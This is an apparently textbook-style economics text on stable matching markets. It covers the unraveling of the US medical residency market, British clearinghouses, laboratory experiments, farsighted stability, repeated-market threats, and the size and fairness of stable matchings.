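The best-documented real market is the one where American hospitals hire newly qualified doctors. Roth describes how, from 1900 on, hospitals competed by making offers a little earlier than their rivals. By 1945 they were hiring students almost two years before graduation. Economists call this process *unraveling*. Offers come earlier each year and at scattered times, and students get less and less time to answer.

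Early hiring hurts both sides, because a hospital knows less about a student who has two more years to study, and the student knows less about what kind of medicine to practise. But if one hospital waits while the others hire early, the best students will already be taken. So each hospital has a reason to hire early, even if all of them would prefer a later date.

In 1945 the medical schools stopped this by refusing to release information about students before an agreed day. The dates held, but hospitals now had so little time that if a first choice took a few days to refuse, the next choices had often accepted posts elsewhere. So hospitals began to make *exploding offers*, which a student had to answer at once, before learning what other offers might come. Early commitment of this kind produced the unstable matching in the hiring example. Some hospitals and students who wanted each other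 failed to match, and some broke their agreements.

The hospitals, schools and students then agreed on a central clearinghouse, which was first used to set matches in 1952. The organisers had planned to use a procedure that could produce unstable matchings and could leave students worse off for ranking hospitals truthfully. They replaced it at the last minute with one equivalent to deferred acceptance.

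American employers of clinical psychologists tried to run deferred acceptance without a central office. On one day a year, they telephoned offers from nine in the morning, and candidates could hold only one offer at a time. These were nearly Gale and Shapley's rules, except that the market closed at four in the afternoon even if employers still had offers to make. Kagel and Roth, in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, explain that if a candidate held an offer until late in the day and then refused it, the employer might have no time left to reach anyone else. Employers therefore pressed candidates to reveal their decisions before the day began. In 1999 this market, too, adopted a clearinghouse.

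The markets failed because participants could not make and answer enough offers in the time they had. Neither failure is evidence that agents dislike stable matchings or cannot recognise a good partner.

A clearinghouse also does not guarantee that the result is stable for people's true preferences. In surveys that Echenique, Wilson and Yariv cite, many American doctors admitted changing their rankings to improve their chances of a match. Close to half of all matches give doctors the programme they ranked first. A simple model of error-prone participants, fitted to the laboratory data, produces 42 per cent such matches, while truthful rankings in the same laboratory markets would produce 16 per cent. But doctors may simply want different programmes, so the high share of first choices does not prove that they misreport.

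### Stable and unstable schemes in Britain

In the late 1960s, British hospitals were hiring medical students a year and a half before graduation. On the advice of a Royal Commission, many regions set up clearinghouses. Nobody yet knew that the procedure mattered, so each region designed its own, which makes the British case closer to an experiment.

Birmingham, in 1966, and Newcastle, in 1967, scored every possible match by multiplying the student's place in the hospital's ranking by the hospital's place in the student's ranking. They made the matches with a product of 1 first, then those with a product of 2, and so on. Birmingham settled ties in the hospitals' favour and Newcastle in the students'.

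In the hiring example, B and x rank each other first and match at once. A and y have a product of 2, because A ranks y second and y ranks A first. C and y also have a product of 2, because C ranks y first and y ranks C second. Birmingham's rule gives y to C and leaves A with z, which is the familiar unstable matching. Newcastle's rule gives y to A, which produces the stable matching, but that rule can fail in other markets. Suppose a student's first choice ranks her third, for a product of 3, and her second choice ranks her first, for a product of 2. She goes to her second choice. If her first choice then loses the two students it preferred to her, she and her first choice form a blocking pair.

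In Britain such a pair could not rematch afterwards, because the health service assigned the posts and the results were compulsory, but it could arrange its match beforehand. If A and y agree to list each other first, the product of their rankings is 1 and the scheme has to match them. By the time Newcastle gave up its scheme in 1981, 80 per cent of the submitted lists contained only one name, that of a partner who had agreed to the match in advance and listed the sender first in return.

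Kagel and Roth summarise Roth's 1991 comparison of the British schemes. Every scheme that failed had produced unstable matchings, while the two largest successful ones produced stable matchings. Edinburgh is the most useful case because it tried both kinds. It began with a priority scheme like those of Birmingham and Newcastle, dropped it, and in 1969 adopted a stable procedure that was still in use three decades later. Differences between regions cannot explain why the second scheme outlasted the first, although other conditions may have changed between the two. Cardiff adopted a stable procedure around 1971, and it also lasted.

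There are exceptions in both directions. Roth found some unstable British schemes that had survived. In 1995 law firms in Vancouver left a stable clearinghouse for trainee lawyers that firms in Ontario and Alberta kept, and in 1997 the dental specialty of periodontics left one that other dental specialties went on using. Kagel and Roth suggest that an unstable scheme can survive if it can enforce every stage of the match, or if hiring early has more drawbacks than benefits. The field evidence covers too few schemes to distinguish between these explanations with any confidence.

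### The same contrast in the laboratory

Kagel and Roth therefore recreated the contrast with paid participants, so that only the procedure differed. Each market had six firms and six workers, half of them highly productive and half less so. A highly productive partner was worth about $15 and a less productive one about $5, with individual differences of up to a dollar. Everyone had three periods to match. Matching in the first period cost each partner $2, in the second $1 and in the last nothing. A firm could make only one offer per period.

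It is easy to see why waiting was dangerous. Suppose the three highly productive firms all wait for the last period, and each is equally likely to approach any of the three highly productive workers. If two approach the same worker, one of them goes without. A given firm then finds a partner with probability

$$1 - \tfrac{8}{27} = \tfrac{19}{27} \approx 0.70,$$

so it risks losing $15 with a probability of about 30 per cent, an expected loss of $4.44. Matching at the start costs only $2.

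After participants had experience with this market, Kagel and Roth added a clearinghouse for anyone still unmatched in the last period. Some groups used deferred acceptance, and others used a priority scheme like Newcastle's. Every stable matching in these markets pairs highly productive firms with highly productive workers, so waiting for the clearinghouse was safe under deferred acceptance.

Under the priority scheme, some pairs could do better by matching early than by waiting. Suppose a highly productive firm and worker rank each other third, so the product of their rankings is 9. If a less productive firm ranks that worker first and she ranks it fourth, their product is 4, and the scheme matches them first because it gives priority to lower products. The highly productive firm and worker would each lose about $10, which they could avoid by matching early for $2.

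The results agreed with the British experience. Participants kept matching early under the priority scheme but gradually began to wait under deferred acceptance. At first most kept trying to match early, but congestion left some of them without a partner, so they ended up in the clearinghouse by accident. Their experience there either reassured them about waiting or confirmed that they had been right to try to match early.

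Only the procedure varied between the groups, so this is good evidence that the procedure can make the difference. The result applies to markets like these, where people lose far more from a bad partner than from matching early. If they lost enough by hiring early, they might wait even under an unstable scheme.

### Estimating preferences from online dating

This field evidence doesn't show whether any real matching has blocking pairs, because checking would require knowing people's preferences. Economists who infer preferences from observed matches have to assume that the matches are stable, which is risky given Rudov's results on slow recovery. To test for stability, they need separate evidence about preferences, such as records of who approached whom.

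Such records are rare outside the laboratory. Echenique and colleagues mention one exception, the detailed data from an online dating site that Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010) used. They estimate users' preferences from whom the users approach on the site, work out which matches would be stable if the estimates were right, and compare these with the matches that actually form. The comparison is not circular, because the estimates don't rely on the final couples.

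It does depend on reading those approaches correctly. A user who never writes to someone may be uninterested, or may be interested but expect no reply. Comola and Fafchamps connect the dating study with the idea that people avoid making offers because rejection hurts. In the clearinghouse experiment, proposers skipped people who ranked them low even though they had nothing to lose.

Behaviour of this kind can make an unstable matching look stable. Take B-x, C-y, A-z again, and suppose that A never approaches y because A wrongly expects y to refuse. A researcher who sees only A's offer to z will conclude that A prefers z, and will miss that A and y are a blocking pair. A stable matching can also look unstable. If people care about something that the site does not record, some of the estimated rankings will be wrong, and couples who would never leave each other may appear to have better options.

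## What stability leaves out

Stability assumes that agents act on immediate gains and can leave a partner without anyone's consent. If agents look ahead or have signed a contract, an unstable matching may last and a stable one may break up. Stability also doesn't measure how many agents find a partner or whether the result is fair.

### Agents who look ahead

An agent who looks ahead may turn down a better partner, or leave a partner to become single. Both can happen in this market from Mauleon, Vannetelbosch and Vergote's *von Neumann-Morgenstern farsightedly stable sets in two-sided matching*. Everyone in the market prefers any partner to none.

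| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | W1 | W2 | W3 |
| F2 | W2 | W1 | W3 |
| F3 | W2 | W1 | W3 |
| W1 | F2 | F3 | F1 |
| W2 | F1 | F2 | F3 |
| W3 | F3 | F1 | F2 |

The only stable matching is F1-W2, F2-W1, F3-W3. Suppose the market is instead at F1-W1, F2-W2, F3-W3, where F3 and W1 are the only blocking pair. If they match, the market may continue like this:

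1. F3 takes W1, which leaves F1 and W3 alone.
2. F1 hires W2, who prefers it to F2.
3. F2 hires W1, who prefers it to F3.
4. F3 goes back to W3.

F3 ends up with the worker it started with, so if it can foresee this, it has little reason to move.

W1 can do better by quitting F1 and staying unemployed for a while. F1 then hires W2 away from F2, and F2 hires W1. By accepting a temporary loss, W1 has moved from her last choice to her first.

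Firms can plan ahead too. In the stable matching, F1 and F2 each prefer the other's worker. If both dismiss their workers, F1 can then hire W1 and F2 can hire W2, because both workers are unemployed. Farsighted agents may therefore leave even a stable matching.

### Why foresight leads back to stable matchings

Since farsighted agents can leave any matching in this example, a definition has to consider where their moves lead. One matching *indirectly dominates* another if a chain of moves leads to it from the other, and everyone who takes part in a move prefers the final matching to the one they are changing. A set of matchings is *farsightedly stable* if

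- no matching in the set indirectly dominates another matching in the set, and
- for every matching outside the set, some matching in the set indirectly dominates it.

Mauleon and colleagues prove that in a one-to-one market with strict preferences, the farsightedly stable sets are exactly the sets whose only member is a stable matching.

Part of the proof is short. Let $\mu$ be a stable matching and $\nu$ any other matching.

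1. In every pair that is together in $\nu$ but not in $\mu$, at least one member prefers $\mu$, because otherwise the two would block $\mu$. That member leaves.
2. Everyone who has a different match in $\mu$ is now alone. The missing pairs of $\mu$ form, and their members all prefer this to being alone.

So $\mu$ indirectly dominates every other matching. The set containing only $\mu$ is therefore farsightedly stable, and no farsightedly stable set contains both $\mu$ and another matching.

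An unstable matching cannot form such a set by itself. If a blocking pair matches, no chain of moves leads back, because one of the two would have to leave the other first and neither would gain by it. Likewise, no chain leads back once an agent has left an unacceptable partner. The hardest step is to rule out sets of several unstable matchings. Mauleon and colleagues show that these always violate one of the two conditions.

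This result supports stability, but it assumes that agents are optimistic. W1 quits because she might end up at F2, even though F1 might hire her back. Under a more cautious rule, agents move only if every outcome they consider possible would make them better off. W1 would then stay, F3 would not approach her, and the unstable matching could last.

Foresight also doesn't help to choose between several stable matchings. In the two-firm example, each of the two stable matchings indirectly dominates the other, so each forms a farsightedly stable set by itself. Outside one-to-one markets, a farsightedly stable set can also contain several matchings. *Matching markets with farsighted couples* (2023) shows that this can happen when couples look for jobs together, even if the market has a stable matching.

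### Larger sets when agents are short-sighted

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's original 1944 definition of a stable set has the same two conditions but allows only one move. One matching dominates another if the members of some group can form their part of the first by rematching among themselves, and all of them gain immediately. Lars Ehlers proved in 2007 that such a set contains every stable matching, but it may also contain unstable ones.

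In the market above, the set consists of the stable matching and a second matching, F1-W1, F2-W2, F3-W3. F3 and W1 still block the second matching, but any matching that pairs them is outside the set because the stable matching dominates it. The stable matching does not dominate the second matching, since F1 and F2 would both be worse off under it. Karmokar and Mishra (2026), in *von Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets in job matching problems*, explain that such a set is stable only as a whole, which is why von Neumann and Morgenstern called stable sets "standards of behavior".

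A one-to-one market has exactly one von Neumann-Morgenstern stable set, but this set can be much larger than the set of stable matchings. *A characterization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern stable set in matching markets* (Lucero Quevedo, Manasero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four agents on each side, where the set contains three stable matchings and at least two unstable ones.

The larger sets are more useful where no stable outcome exists. Karmokar and Mishra study firms that pay wages and hire teams of workers who may be complements. If only one matching maximizes total surplus, the outcomes that combine this matching with any individually rational division of the surplus form a stable set. This set predicts who works where but hardly restricts wages.

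### When only one side looks ahead

Suppose the firms look ahead and the workers consider only their immediate gain. In the three-firm market, F1 and F2 can still dismiss their workers to swap them. After the swap, W1 will not quit, because she would immediately be unemployed, and F3 would gain nothing lasting by hiring her. The unstable matching can therefore last.

In *Do Stable Outcomes Survive in Marriage Problems with Myopic and Farsighted Players?*, Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2020) prove a general version using a stable set adapted to such markets. If some individually rational matching is at least as good for every firm as the firm-optimal matching, and better for some firms, then the set contains no ordinary stable matching.

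Dogan and Ehlers (2026) prove in *Existence of myopic-farsighted stable sets in matching markets* that a stable set of this mixed kind always exists. When one side looks ahead and the other does not, the matching produced by a modified form of deferred acceptance is such a set by itself. The modification removes offers that displace other firms without helping the firm that makes them. Here it removes F3's offer to W1, and the result is F1-W1, F2-W2, F3-W3.

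None of this matters if we can repeatedly remove pairs who rank each other first among those remaining until nobody is left, as in the hiring example or any market with aligned preferences. Herings and colleagues show that the unique stable matching is then the only prediction, no matter which agents look ahead.

### Contracts and consent

Contracts can keep a blocking pair apart even if both members want to match with each other. In the hiring example, a long contract binding y to C would preserve the unstable matching B-x, C-y, A-z. A permanent job for z would do the same, because A could not dismiss her to make room for y.

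Diamantoudi, Miyagawa and Xue (2015), in *Decentralized matching*, study a market in which firms with vacant posts make offers each period. They consider equilibria where agents' strategies do not change over time. If all contracts expire after one period, the matching is stable in every period. If firms offer permanent jobs, or if both sides commit, the final matching may be unstable. With permanent jobs, it may be worse for every worker, and better for every firm, than any stable matching. This may be because a worker who turns down an offer can no longer count on a better post becoming vacant.

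Other commitments let the partner veto a separation, as in the model of Yang and Sun (2021), *Efficiency, stability, and commitment in senior level job matching markets*. Stable matchings still exist under this rule, but it can also preserve matchings that would otherwise break up. If every separation required consent, partners would agree only to changes that left them no worse off, so every Pareto efficient matching would last. B-x, C-y, A-z would last, for example, because C would never agree to lose y. With side payments, A might be able to buy the consent of C and z.

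Agents may also keep a commitment as insurance. *The Persistence of Commitment in Dynamic Matching*, by He and Li, adds new arrivals to Yang and Sun's model. An agent who ends a committed partnership may gain at first but be worse off in the final period. Because agents foresee this, they keep some partnerships longer than they would without new arrivals.

### Threats in markets that repeat

Hospitals hire new doctors every year, so they can reward or punish one another for what happened in earlier years. Ce Liu (2023), in *Stability in repeated matching markets*, gives an example with two urban hospitals, U1 and U2, and a rural one, R. Each has two posts a year, and five new workers arrive every year. The value of a worker to each hospital is:

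| | W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 | W5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| U2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

W1 and W2 prefer U2 to U1, the other three workers prefer U1, and all five rank R last but above unemployment. In a single year there are two stable matchings. The one the hospitals prefer assigns W1 and W3 to U1, and W2 and W4 to U2. The one the workers prefer assigns W3 and W4 to U1, and W1 and W2 to U2. In both, R gets only W5 and has an empty post.

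Now suppose the hospitals follow a different plan, in which R hires W2, U1 hires W1 and W5, and U2 hires W3 and W4. This is unstable, because U1 would like to replace W5 with W2, who would come. U1 would then get 9 that year instead of 6. But if any hospital departs from the plan, everyone switches permanently to the workers' favourite stable matching, which gives U1 only 5 a year. If U1 values a payoff one year later at $\delta$ times its present value, it keeps to the plan when

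$$\frac{6}{1-\delta} \ge 9 + \frac{5\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means $\delta \ge 3/4$. The threat is credible because the punishment is itself a stable matching, so nobody gains by refusing to carry it out.

Some firms are immune to such threats. If all five workers preferred U1 to U2 and U2 to R, U1 could hire its favourites, W1 and W2, every year whatever the others did. U2 could then always hire W3 and W4. The stable matching would be the only possible outcome, however patient the hospitals were. Ce Liu shows that in large markets where agents broadly agree about quality, only a small elite of firms is immune in this way.

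For the other firms, patience makes many outcomes possible, and the theory does not predict which one will occur. The hospitals must see one another's hiring and agree on a plan, much as firms do when they promise not to poach each other's staff. The workers cannot take part in the threats because they are in the market for only one year. Under the plan, W2 goes to her last choice even though U1 wants her. Rui He (2026), in *Repeated Matching Market with Transfers and Constraints*, finds that future punishment can also sustain unstable matchings when firms pay wages and face limits on hiring.

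### How many agents find a partner

In Gutin, Neary and Yeo's smallest example, a stable matching fills only half the posts that another matching would. Call the firms G and H and the workers r and s:

| Agent | Acceptable partners, best first |
|---|---|
| G | r, s |
| H | r |
| r | G, H |
| s | G |

The only stable matching is G-r, although G-s, H-r would employ both workers.

This is the worst case. To prove it, let $M$ be an individually rational matching with as many pairs as possible, and let $S$ be a stable matching.

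1. Every pair in $M$ has at least one member with a partner in $S$. If both were alone in $S$, they would block it, since each accepts the other.
2. No agent belongs to two pairs in $M$, so choosing one such member from each pair gives $|M|$ different agents with partners in $S$.
3. Each pair in $S$ contains only two agents, so $S$ has at least $|M|/2$ pairs.

Repeating the example in separate copies gives a market of any size in which half the possible matches are missing. Choosing another stable matching would not help, because every stable matching leaves the same agents unmatched. Employing more people would require stopping G and r from matching or changing whom agents find acceptable. This loss of matches is separate from the loss of total welfare, which side payments can prevent if money is worth the same to everyone.

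### Whether a stable matching is fair

Stability protects agents only as far as they have alternatives. In the hiring example, z has her last choice and can do nothing about it, because A and B prefer the workers they have. The rural hospital in Ce Liu's example is in the same position in both stable matchings.

Suppose side payments are allowed, and one firm can hire either of two identical workers to produce 10. In every stable outcome the firm keeps all 10, because the unemployed worker would undercut any positive wage. If a second identical firm enters, any common wage from 0 to 10 is stable. The workers are no more productive, but they can now earn something because neither has to compete with an unemployed rival.

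One can therefore object that judging matchings by stability means accepting unequal bargaining positions. The definition takes as given the number of firms, who can wait and whom each firm wants. If A ranks y above z out of prejudice, z's envy of y still does not count as justified, because the definition uses A's own ranking. When there are several stable matchings, the one chosen can also heavily favour one side.

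The usual reply is that a theory can use stability to predict outcomes, and treat it as a condition for a matching to last, without approving of those outcomes. An arrangement that gave z the job at A might be fairer, but A and y would abandon it if they were free to. This risk is a practical reason for a central office to choose a stable procedure, since many unstable schemes in Britain failed.

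The reply does not settle what a central office should do when agents cannot make private deals, as with Turkish college places. The case for stability then has to rest on fairness. Ruling out justified envy is fair if a college ranks students by something that ought to decide who gets a place, such as a relevant exam score. The argument is much less convincing if the ranking reflects prejudice or family connections.

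Even as a prediction, stability depends on circumstances that people can change. If a new firm wanted z and she preferred it to C, she would move there without anyone having to enforce it. The effects of rules that restrict leaving are harder to predict, since permanent jobs can make every worker worse off in Diamantoudi, Miyagawa and Xue's model.
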